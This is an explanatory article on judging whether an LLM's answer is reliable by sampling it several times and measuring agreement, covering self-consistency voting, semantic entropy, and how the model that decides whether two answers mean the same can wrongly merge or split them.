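# Can agreement among AI answers be trusted when a model judges whether they agree?

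## How is an AI answer checked by asking again and comparing?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently even when what they write is false. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Users usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily spot a false one. One way to check an answer is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the replies. If all ten replies give the same date, the user has more reason to trust it than if they give six different dates. This check doesn't require a reference book or access to the inside of the model, but it does require a way to tell whether two replies give the same answer. This is easy when the answers are numbers, but when they are sentences, people usually have another model compare them.

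### Why the same question gets different answers

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. The model computes each new set of probabilities from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the reply.

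A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. As *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, a setting below one makes the likeliest tokens likelier still, and a setting above one gives the rarer tokens more of a chance. At zero there is no chance left in it, and the model takes the top-ranked token every time. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the formula:

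P_T(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σ_j exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(t) is the raw score that the model assigns to token t, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with raw scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the first token has a 73% chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 62% at temperature 2.

Replies at temperature zero should be identical, but often they aren't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sampling 1,000 replies at temperature zero to one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The paper traces the differences to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number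 of requests changes from moment to moment, which changes the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers.

Many newer reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, don't let users control the temperature. According to *Options and Reasoning Effort*, part of the Nette software project's documentation, the newest Claude and OpenAI models reject a request that sets a temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the setting. The replies still vary. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1, sent the same prompt twice with the temperature nominally at zero, reached the same final answer by two different derivations.

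This variation is useful for checking answers because a handful of replies gives a rough picture of how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. If every reply were a copy of the first, the user would learn nothing by asking again.

### Voting when the answer is a number or a letter

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a method called self-consistency. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, sampled many replies, extracted the final answer from each, and took the most common one. In symbols, the chosen answer is the value a that maximises Σ 1(a_i = a), where a_i is the answer in the i-th reply and 1(·) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

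In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B always chose the most likely token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled replies reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. With forty samples per question, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

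Wang and colleagues also noticed that the share of replies matching the winning answer rose and fell with accuracy, so a low share could be a sign that the model was unsure. The same samples can therefore be used both to pick an answer by vote and to judge how far to trust it. Any number that measures how far a set of answers agree is an agreement score, and the simplest one is the share held by the largest group.

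Voting works because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model which is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers scatter. If the other 70% of replies are spread evenly over ten wrong numbers, then in forty samples the right answer gets about twelve votes and each wrong one about three. But if a single wrong number gets 40% of all replies, it wins, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) observes that extra samples only reinforce it.

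Models have improved considerably since 2022, and voting now adds less to their accuracy. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) describes a model that solves 98% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, on the first attempt, which leaves few errors for voting to correct. Reasoning models are also wrong less often but, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), they more often repeat the same wrong answer when they are wrong. This affects both the vote and the agreement score, because repeated errors look like agreement.

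In all of this, code can check whether two answers are the same without any judgement. It finds the number after the words "The answer is" and compares it with the others. In multiple-choice tests the answer is one letter, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls the comparison "trivial". Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers for this reason. They wrote that extending it to open text would require a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

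### Three ways to judge whether two texts mean the same

Even short answers that mean the same thing can be written differently. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which a program that compares characters would count as two answers. With full sentences, nearly every reply is unique, so a vote among ten replies could give each reply one vote. A model, called the sameness judge, therefore has to decide which replies count as the same. There are three common kinds of sameness judge.

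An entailment model is trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) count two answers as the same only if each follows from the other. One direction is not enough because "she was born in Lyon in 1950" entails "she was born in Lyon", but the shorter sentence leaves out the year. They also put the question in front of both answers, because "Paris" entails nothing on its own but amounts to a full sentence after "What is the capital of France?" Their entailment model, DeBERTa-large, is small by current standards at 1.5 billion parameters, so each comparison takes little compute relative to generating the answers.

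Embedding similarity instead uses an encoder to turn each answer into a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in space. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how close the answers are: cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe one widely used encoder, SentenceBERT, in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*. Because the cosine is a matter of degree, grouping answers also requires a threshold, perhaps 0.9, above which two answers count as the same. The method is fast because ten answers need only ten passes through the encoder, while an entailment model may have to compare 45 pairs in both directions. However, a general-purpose encoder responds largely to topic and wording. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) note in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual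 Equivalence* that it scores "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" as highly similar.

The third kind of judge is a prompted general-purpose language model. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first semantically entails the second. The model had to respond with "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". With other prompts, the model judges directly whether two answers mean the same thing, or gives a graded score.

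Researchers have to choose a rule for when two answers count as the same, and Farquhar and colleagues used two rules in one paper. For sentence-length answers, they used GPT-3.5 and required each answer to entail the other. For short answers about people's biographies, they went back to DeBERTa, which misses more true matches, and relaxed the rule so that two answers counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. The relaxed rule would group the two sentences about Lyon together, though whether it should depends on whether the user cares about the year.

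### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn and colleagues used their entailment rule to build an agreement score called semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed further. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it grows as the outcomes become more numerous and more equally likely. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over meanings, so differences in wording alone don't affect it.

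The procedure has three steps. In the 2024 version, the researchers first sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1. They also sample one answer at temperature 0.1, which they treat as the model's best attempt, and try to predict whether that answer is correct.

The next step is to group the answers. The first answer starts the first group. The sameness judge then compares each later answer with one member of each existing group. If the answer matches, it joins that group, and if it matches none, it starts a new one. Comparing with only one member per group saves many comparisons, and it is valid as long as sameness carries over, meaning that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C.

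Last, the entropy. The probability p(c) of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, rescaled so that all groups together add up to one. Then

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where the sum runs over the groups and the logarithm is the natural one. Kuhn and colleagues give a small example with the capital of France. If a model produces "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, there are three meanings and the entropy is 0.94. Replace "Rome" with "It's Paris". An entropy computed over wordings stays at 0.94, because there are still three strings. Once the two Paris answers share a group, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33.

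Many commercial services do not disclose their models' token probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a count-based version, discrete semantic entropy, in which p(c) is the number of answers in the group divided by the number sampled. Ten answers in groups of seven, two and one give an entropy of −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.80. Ten answers in one group give 0, and ten answers in ten groups give log 10, about 2.30. The researchers found that this version performed about as well as the original.

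McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the count-based score is too low on average, because a sample as small as ten answers may miss rare meanings. This tends to make the answers seem to agree more than they should, even when they are grouped perfectly. For example, suppose the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. If there are five or more possible meanings, ten answers will miss at least one on average.

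Longer texts take extra steps to check because two paragraphs may agree on some claims and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues had a model break each biography into single claims and write, for each claim, six questions that it might answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question, computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged the entropies across the claim's questions.

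An older method for long texts doesn't group the answers. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, took one main reply, sampled twenty more to the same prompt, and checked each sentence of the main reply against each of the twenty. They tried five ways of comparing, including an entailment model, a word-level embedding measure called BERTScore, and a prompted language model. In the prompted version, they asked the model whether each sample supported the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1, anything else scores 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If fifteen of the twenty samples support a sentence and five do not, it scores 0.25.

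### The comparison and the summary

These methods look rather different, but Hoche and colleagues describe a common structure behind methods that measure agreement in meaning. A sameness judge compares the answers in pairs and fills a table S, in which the entry S_ij records how far answers i and j agree. A formula F then boils the table down to one number, the uncertainty U:

U = F(S)

In semantic entropy, F uses the table to sort the answers into groups and then computes the entropy of those groups. Other methods skip the grouping and work directly on the graded similarities. SelfCheckGPT loosely fits the pattern because it compares one reply with all the others and averages the results. Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have worked mostly on F and used an existing model as the judge, usually one trained for another job. This is risky because F has only the table to work with.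 If the table records Paris and Madrid as the same answer, no choice of F will reliably separate them.

A judge that sorts answers into groups can make two kinds of error. One is a false merge, which puts two answers with different meanings in the same group and makes agreement look higher than it is. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. A judge that overlooked the last letter would count these answers as full agreement.

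A false split puts two answers with the same meaning in different groups, which makes agreement look lower than it is. Farquhar and colleagues also describe an example of this error. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1 October 1998" in some replies and "1998" in others. The judge put these in separate groups, so a correct answer received a warning. A false merge is more serious because it can let a wrong answer through marked as reliable, while a false split wastes a reviewer's time.

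Researchers test an agreement score by computing it for many questions with known answers and checking whether wrong answers get higher warning scores. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two wrong answers have entropies of 1.2 and 0.2, and three right ones have 0, 0.1 and 0.5, there are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC measures only the ranking, so someone who wants a system to reply "I do not know" above a certain entropy still has to choose the cut-off.

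### What the check takes for granted

Trusting an answer because of its agreement score assumes that the judge has grouped the answers correctly and that answers which agree are likely to be true. Either assumption can fail. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), additional votes can produce "a confident shared error" if it is unclear which answers are equivalent or if the samples share the same mistake.

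Farquhar and colleagues were careful about the second assumption. They designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that a change in the random draw changes the answer. The sotorasib replies are their example. They distinguished these from consistent errors, where a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, perhaps because it learned a common misconception from its training data or because its reasoning fails in a systematic way. Those answers all fall into one group, so the entropy is zero, just as it is for a fact the model knows well. The researchers stated that their method does not help with systematic errors and does not guarantee factual accuracy. They argued that it was still worth using because confabulations made up a large part of the mistakes of the models they tested, which were LLaMA 2, Falcon, Mistral and GPT-4.

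*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later gave consistent errors a working definition. The model answers a question once at temperature zero and fifteen more times at temperature 0.5. An error counts as consistent if the first answer is wrong and the other fifteen all mean the same as the first. An entailment model judges whether they do, so its mistakes can change the count of consistent errors. One false split among the sixteen answers is enough to remove an error from the count, and a false merge can add one.

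## How far can one wrong grouping move the score?

Suppose someone samples ten answers from a model about the dose of a drug, and six are 5 mg and four are 50 mg. If the sameness judge keeps the two doses apart, the largest group's share is 0.6 and the semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) ≈ 0.67 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If the judge treats "5 mg" and "50 mg" as the same answer, the largest share becomes 1.0 and the entropy 0, as if the model had given the same dose ten times. Entropy can't go below 0, so any cut-off that accepts some answers would also accept this one.

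Suppose all ten answers mean 5 mg, but three of them add advice about taking the tablet with food, and the judge puts those three in a separate group. The entropy should be 0, but it comes out at 0.61. A real disagreement of seven answers against three would give the same number, so a user who sees only the score can't tell the two cases apart.

### Why merges lower the score and splits raise it

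If two groups hold shares p and q of the answers, merging them reduces the entropy by

(p + q) · h(p / (p + q)), where h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

Here h is the entropy of a two-way split, which is above zero whenever both groups contain answers. Merging two groups therefore always lowers the entropy, and splitting one always raises it. For example, ten answers in groups of five, three and two have an entropy of 1.03. Merging the two smaller groups lowers it to 0.69, and merging the two larger ones lowers it to 0.50. A merge can't reduce the largest group's share, but it may leave it unchanged.

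When a judge wrongly merges whole groups, the answers always look more trustworthy than they should, and when it wrongly splits a group, they look less trustworthy. A false merge is also less likely to be found, because it raises no alarm and nobody has a reason to check the answers. A false split does raise an alarm, and the person who responds can see that the answers agree.

A judge that misplaces a single answer makes both errors at once, and then the score can move either way:

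| What the judge does with six "5 mg" and four "50 mg" | Groups | Largest share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups them correctly | 6 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Puts one "50 mg" with the "5 mg" answers | 7 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Puts one "5 mg" with the "50 mg" answers | 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Merges the two doses | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

One stray answer barely matters here. The damage comes when the judge gets a whole meaning wrong.

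False splits of that size happen when answers carry extra detail. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris" and a longer reply that adds that the city is iconic, romantic and more than 2,000 years old, which the two-way entailment rule puts in separate groups. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found that longer answers came with more groups, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between average length and number of groups on one question set. If every answer ends up in its own group, the count-based entropy is at its maximum for every question and can't rank the questions. One remedy is to shorten the answers first, as in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), which extracted a terse answer from each reply and grouped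 those instead.

The opposite collapse happened in *Functional Entropy* (2026), which applied an entailment model to computer code. The model put all the sampled programs in one group for over 80% of the Python and SQL prompts. The entropy for those prompts was zero whether or not the code worked, and the score did little better than guessing. Grouping the programs by whether they did the same thing gave a much wider spread of group counts and better results. The paper attributes the difference to the grouping, since the entropy formula was the same.

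### How errors on pairs add up

A judge compares answers two at a time, so even a low error rate per pair can make a wrong group likely. With six answers of one kind and four of another, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs that the judge should keep apart. Suppose it wrongly links each pair with a probability of 5%, independently, and any single link is enough to join the two groups. The chance of at least one wrong link is then 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, and one wrong link lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.

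Some existing systems need only one link to put an answer or claim in a group. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for checking answers to questions about images, links answers that entail each other and merges all those connected by a chain of links, with a filter to keep contradictory answers apart. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a claim joins a group if it matches at least one member, and a later step breaks up the larger groups.

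Kuhn and colleagues' procedure is less vulnerable to a wrong match because it compares each new answer with only one member per group. If the first answer is "5 mg" and the judge never misses a true match, it can wrongly match only the four "50 mg" answers, each in one comparison. The chance of at least one wrong match is about 19%, and usually only one answer is misplaced, which gives an entropy of 0.61. Kaur and colleagues argue that relying on one member still makes wrong assignments too easy, so they average the entailment score over all members of a group. One wrong match among six members then gives an average of about 0.17, which is too low for the answer to join the group, since their rule requires more than 0.33 when only one group exists.

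This assumes that the errors are independent, and with short answers they mostly won't be. If six replies read exactly "5 mg" and four read exactly "50 mg", the judge makes the same comparison 24 times, and an entailment model returns the same result each time. Suppose it has a 5% chance of getting this pair wrong. The chance of a wrong merge is then 5%, rather than the 71% it would be with independent errors, but when it happens, all 24 pairs merge. Averaging over members doesn't help, because every member gets the same wrong score. Sampling more answers doesn't help either.

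In both cases, the judge is right on 95% of these pairs on average. Accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how often the score will be badly wrong, unless we also know whether the errors cluster on particular meanings.

### When the order of the answers matters

The shortcut of comparing an answer with only one member of each group assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This may not hold for a judge's verdicts, because a judge may accept two small differences but reject their sum. Embedding similarity shows this most clearly. Suppose three answers are arrows in a plane, each 20 degrees from the next. Neighbouring arrows have a cosine of 0.94, which passes a threshold of 0.9. The outer two are 40 degrees apart, and their cosine of 0.77 fails.

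The groups then depend on which answer comes first. Suppose four replies give 5 mg, two give "5 to 10 mg" and four give 10 mg, and a lenient judge matches the range with either dose but doesn't match the doses with each other. If a range comes first, every reply joins its group and the entropy is 0. If a single dose comes first, the ranges join it and the other dose forms its own group, so the same replies and verdicts produce groups of six and four, with an entropy of 0.67. When the answers are in random order, a range comes first 20% of the time.

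Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged this in an appendix. They wrote that their judge was slightly "soft", so the groups might depend on the order of the comparisons, but that this caused no noticeable problem because most of the matches they inspected were clear-cut. That is plausible for short trivia answers but less so for messy ones. When they checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand at a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, only 61% were correct.

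Later systems still use this shortcut. For example, *Propaganda AI* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge and compares later answers only with the first answer in each group. HEDGE instead groups all linked answers together, so their order doesn't matter, but in the example above this would put all ten answers in one group every time.

### What ten samples miss

If a model answers "50 mg" 10% of the time and gives one other answer the rest of the time, about 35% of users who draw ten samples (0.9¹⁰) will see ten identical answers and an entropy of 0, however good the judge is. The true entropy is 0.33, and the average estimate over many such checks is 0.27.

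McCabe and colleagues measured this bias and corrected it with a method from ecology, where researchers face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. The number of groups with only one answer in them is a clue, because many one-off answers suggest that more are still unseen. If f of the n answers are one-offs, the estimated coverage of the sample is C = 1 − f/n. The corrected entropy is

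H = −Σ C p log(C p) / (1 − (1 − C p)ⁿ)

where p is a group's share in the sample. Multiplying by C shrinks the observed shares to make room for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a group of that size turns up in the sample at all, so rare groups count for more. For ten answers in groups of seven, two and one, C is 0.9, and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00.

This formula breaks down when every answer is a one-off, because C is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on the entailment model's graded probabilities. They tested this version on five models and four question sets, treating the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. With ten samples, its mean squared error was 31% to 64% lower than the plain count's in all twenty combinations. The largest gain was for Mistral 7B on biomedical questions,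 where the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. It was also better at flagging wrong answers, ranking fourth or fifth of eleven methods, while the plain count ranked from seventh to last. On three questions its estimate was about ten times too high, because a very rare meaning appeared by chance among the first ten answers.

The correction takes the groups as given, so it can't undo a false merge. If the judge groups "5 mg" with "50 mg", no one-off answers remain, C is 1, and the formula still returns 0. The correction also increases the error from some false splits. If ten answers agree and the judge wrongly separates one, the true entropy is 0, but the plain estimate is 0.33 and the corrected one is 0.53. McCabe and colleagues, who separately compared several grouping methods with human labels, warn that frequent false splits can push the final estimate too high.

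### Scores that skip the groups

Several methods use degrees of similarity instead of a yes-or-no decision. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, argue that semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as no closer than "apple" and "house". They put the graded similarities in a table, scale it so that its diagonal adds up to one, and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues, which replace the group shares. If the table contains only full matches and complete mismatches, and the answers form clean groups, the result can equal semantic entropy.

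A simplified version of their method, applied to the dosage example, gives each pair of answers with the same dose a similarity of 1 and each pair with different doses a similarity of s. The entropy is 0.67 when s is 0, as before, and falls to 0.55 when s is 0.5, to 0.19 when s is 0.9, and to 0 when s is 1. Uncertainty about whether the doses match therefore lowers the score only a little, where a grouping method might have reduced it to 0. The order of the answers also no longer matters. But if the judge confidently scores the two doses as nearly the same, the score still misses most of the disagreement.

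Nikitin and colleagues build the table from an entailment model's labels, counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0 in each direction, and then smooth it. Across 60 pairings of models and question sets, their method did better overall than semantic entropy. The AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 with Llama 2 70B on trivia questions, but fell from 0.78 to 0.76 with Falcon 40B on one set of Google search questions. The method ranked among the top three in McCabe and colleagues' comparison.

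Nguyen and colleagues also drop the groups. Their score is

−(1/n) Σ_i log Σ_j exp(f(i, j)/τ)

where f(i, j) is the similarity of answers i and j, and τ sets how much the closest matches dominate. The choice of f matters a great deal. One of their options is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. "The dose is 5 mg" and "The dose is 50 mg" share four words of five, so they score 0.8.

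*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) lets each answer belong partly to several groups. In tests on four question sets, partial membership gave a higher AUROC than forcing each answer into one group. Li and Du also varied the source of the similarities, from almost pure entailment scores to almost pure embedding similarity. An even mix worked best, and almost pure embedding similarity did worst. They attribute the poor embedding result to the encoder's focus on topic, which makes the model look more certain than it is.

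## How accurate are the models that judge whether two answers mean the same?

Researchers often test a sameness judge only through the final AUROC, which also depends on the entropy formula, the number of samples and the questions. A more direct test is to give the judge answers whose meaning is already known and check how it scores or groups them. In September 2026, Hoche and colleagues built pairs of such answers to expose the weaknesses of common judges, and found large errors in every kind of judge they tried.

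### Pairs built to expose mistakes

One test of embedding similarity started with answers that Llama 3.1 8B had given to questions from Google searches, keeping only those that contained the reference answer word for word. The model then replaced the key fact in each answer with a plausible wrong one and left the rest of the sentence alone. In one example, "Charles Darwin" became "Alfred Wallace" in a sentence about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859.

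A general-purpose sentence encoder gave a mean cosine of 0.91 across 1,000 such pairs. As with Paris and Madrid, the two sentences share their topic and nearly all their words. The encoder's input also leaves out the question, so nothing in it indicates that the name matters more than anything else in the sentence.

Some methods skip the separate encoder and use the internal numbers from which the answering model computes its next-token probabilities. Hoche and colleagues took these numbers at the last token of each answer and compared right and wrong answers to the same question that ended in the same four words, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and the same sentence with Jack Nicholson. The 491 pairs they found had a mean cosine similarity of 0.87. The model uses the numbers at the last token to predict what comes next, and what follows "the role in the film" depends little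 on which actor the sentence named.

Entailment models had the opposite problem. Hoche and colleagues sampled twenty answers per question, kept the correct ones, and paired the shortest with the longest. One pair matched "Charles Darwin" with a full sentence that also gave the year of publication. Across 1,000 such pairs, the entailment probability, averaged over both directions, was only 0.29, although both answers in each pair gave the same fact.

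They attribute this to the extra detail in the long answers, which blocks entailment in one direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the long answers reliably entailed the short ones, that direction alone would bring the average up to about 0.5. The entailment model must often have rejected that direction too. In another test, they compared full-sentence answers with the bare reference answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris" with "Paris". The entailment model averaged 0.27, even though these sentences need no extra detail. Both results may be partly because developers train entailment models on complete sentences written by people, not on bare names.

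All of these scores are averages, so they don't show what share of pairs a judge would get wrong. An embedding judge with a threshold of 0.9 would treat a typical Darwin and Wallace pair as the same answer, and one with a threshold of 0.95 would not. But the same encoder gave matching answers an average of only 0.36 when one was a full sentence and the other a bare name, so any threshold high enough to separate Darwin from Wallace would also separate most of those matching answers.

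### A judge trained on right and wrong answers

Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder to compare the facts that answer a question. They used ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 questions, and had a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, mark each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. For 1,720 questions there were at least two right answers and one wrong one. From each of these they drew two right answers, a and r, and a wrong one, w, and trained the encoder to reduce

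loss = max(0, s(a, w) − s(a, r) + 0.2)

where s is the cosine similarity. If the wrong answer scores 0.9 against a and the right one scores 0.8, the loss is 0.3, and training adjusts the encoder to shrink it. Once the right answer scores at least 0.2 higher than the wrong one, the loss is zero. The encoder reads the question together with each answer, so it can learn which part of the sentence matters.

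This assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing, which is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Name a continent".

The wrong answers used in training mattered most. Using one of the uncertainty scores, Hoche and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.68 with the untrained encoder. Training on pairs of right answers alone lowered it to 0.65, and adding wrong answers taken from other questions raised it to 0.71. With wrong answers to the same question, it reached 0.76. An encoder can use topic to distinguish answers to different questions, but it has to recognize the fact each answer states when the question is the same. Leaving out the question text had a much smaller effect, lowering the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.74.

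The new judge also did better on the specially built pairs:

| Pair | Same meaning? | Existing judge | Its mean score | New judge's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key fact replaced | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Same last four words | No | Internal numbers of the answering model | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference | Yes | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

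With the new judge, two answers count as the same if they score above 0.5, so all four averages are on the correct side. But two of them, 0.45 and 0.57, are so close to 0.5 that the judge probably still misjudges many individual pairs. The pairs also come from the same collection of questions as the training data, though from a different part of it.

The main test used six other models and six other question sets, three of them with questions about images. Each model answered three sets, for 18 combinations. The researchers put the new encoder into each of seven existing uncertainty methods. One of these is a token-probability method that doesn't compare answers, and there the encoder only weights the tokens. The AUROC rose in 120 of the 126 comparisons. The best existing method averaged 0.68 and the best new version 0.76, while semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The new encoder was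 also about thirty times faster than the entailment model.

That starting point of 0.61 is low compared with the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy in 2024, on other models and partly other questions. Their prompt asked for a single brief sentence, and the answers averaged 96 characters. Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on length or form, which is closer to how people use chatbots but produces the uneven answers that entailment models handle worst. When Phi-3.5 answered trivia questions, standard semantic entropy scored 0.46, which is worse than guessing, and the new judge raised it to 0.84. On one set of image questions, the average rose only from 0.64 to 0.67. With short answers in a uniform style, a better judge would probably help less than the headline figure suggests.

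The encoder is also never trained on pairs of wrong answers, though a sameness judge must often compare them. Hoche and colleagues argue that it learns sameness rather than truth. In their example, two ways of saying that Madrid is the capital of France score 0.98, about the same as two ways of saying Paris. That is encouraging, but it is only one example, and nothing in the training directly teaches the encoder to distinguish Madrid from Rome. If it treated them as the same answer, a model that was guessing among wrong capitals would appear confident.

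They also found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the AUROC of count-based semantic entropy from 0.72 to 0.75, which is consistent with too many merges at the lower threshold. They kept 0.5 because choosing the threshold on the test questions would have made the comparison unfair.

### Groups made by a model and by a person

Pairs designed to be hard show where a judge fails, but not how often it fails on ordinary answers. McCabe and colleagues compared several judges' decisions with a person's on unaltered answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo write questions with more than one right answer, such as naming a continent, and kept 131 of them. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning.

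The researchers then grouped the same answers using an entailment model, GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge, and an embedding model at several thresholds. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge agreed with the person. It also gives the normalised mutual information, which measures how well one grouping predicts the other, from 0 when the groupings are unrelated to 1 when they are identical.

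| Judge | Agreement on pairs, several meanings | Mutual information, several meanings | Agreement on pairs, one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Embedding, cosine of at least 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Embedding, cosine of at least 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

The first two columns cover questions where the person found several meanings among the answers. On these questions, the three kinds of judge scored similarly when the embedding threshold was strict, but lowering it to 0.85 made the groups much worse. This fits Hoche and colleagues' result for the encoder, but also shows that a strict threshold can work fairly well when answers are short and differ in their main noun, as "Asia" and "Africa" do.

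The last column covers questions where the person put all 100 answers in one group, so the only possible mistake is a false split. GPT-4o-mini separated 20% of the pairs, while the entailment model, which is much smaller and specialised, separated 11%. The prompt may be part of the reason GPT-4o-mini did worse. It is the entailment prompt from Farquhar and colleagues, so GPT-4o-mini could reject a match over an extra detail, as an entailment model does. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

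Farquhar and colleagues earlier evaluated both prompted models and entailment models as judges. Hoche and colleagues cite this work as showing that switching between existing judges brings only limited improvement. McCabe and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. They chose the entailment model for their main experiments because it performed about as well at a lower cost.

An agreement of 0.85 means the judge and the person who sorted the answers disagreed on 15% of pairs. Some of those disagreements may not be errors by the judge, because only one person sorted the answers and nobody knows how often a second person would have sorted them differently.

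### How a judge can be 94% accurate and still fail these tests

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, reported a much better result, with grouping that was 94% accurate. They picked 100 questions at random from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, sampled ten answers to each from Llama 3.1 8B, and grouped the answers with an entailment model. To check the grouping, they asked Claude 4.5 whether each group held only one meaning and whether different groups held different meanings, then reviewed Claude's judgments by hand. Most of the errors came from putting long-winded versions of "I don't know" into separate groups, even though they meant the same thing.

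This seems to conflict with the 0.29 that Hoche and colleagues measured. Both teams used questions from Google searches, answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and an entailment model from the DeBERTa family. They differed mainly in which answers they compared. Lamb and colleagues put ten example questions with answers in the prompt, which encourages short replies in a uniform style. Hoche and colleagues compared the shortest and longest of twenty answers, so they measured the judge where it was most likely to fail.

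A made-up example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a judge makes a mistake on 80% of questions whose answers vary a lot in length, and on 2% of all other questions. If 5% of the questions are of the first kind, the judge gets about 94% right overall. If 40% are, because users put no limits on how the model answers, the same judge gets only about 67% right.

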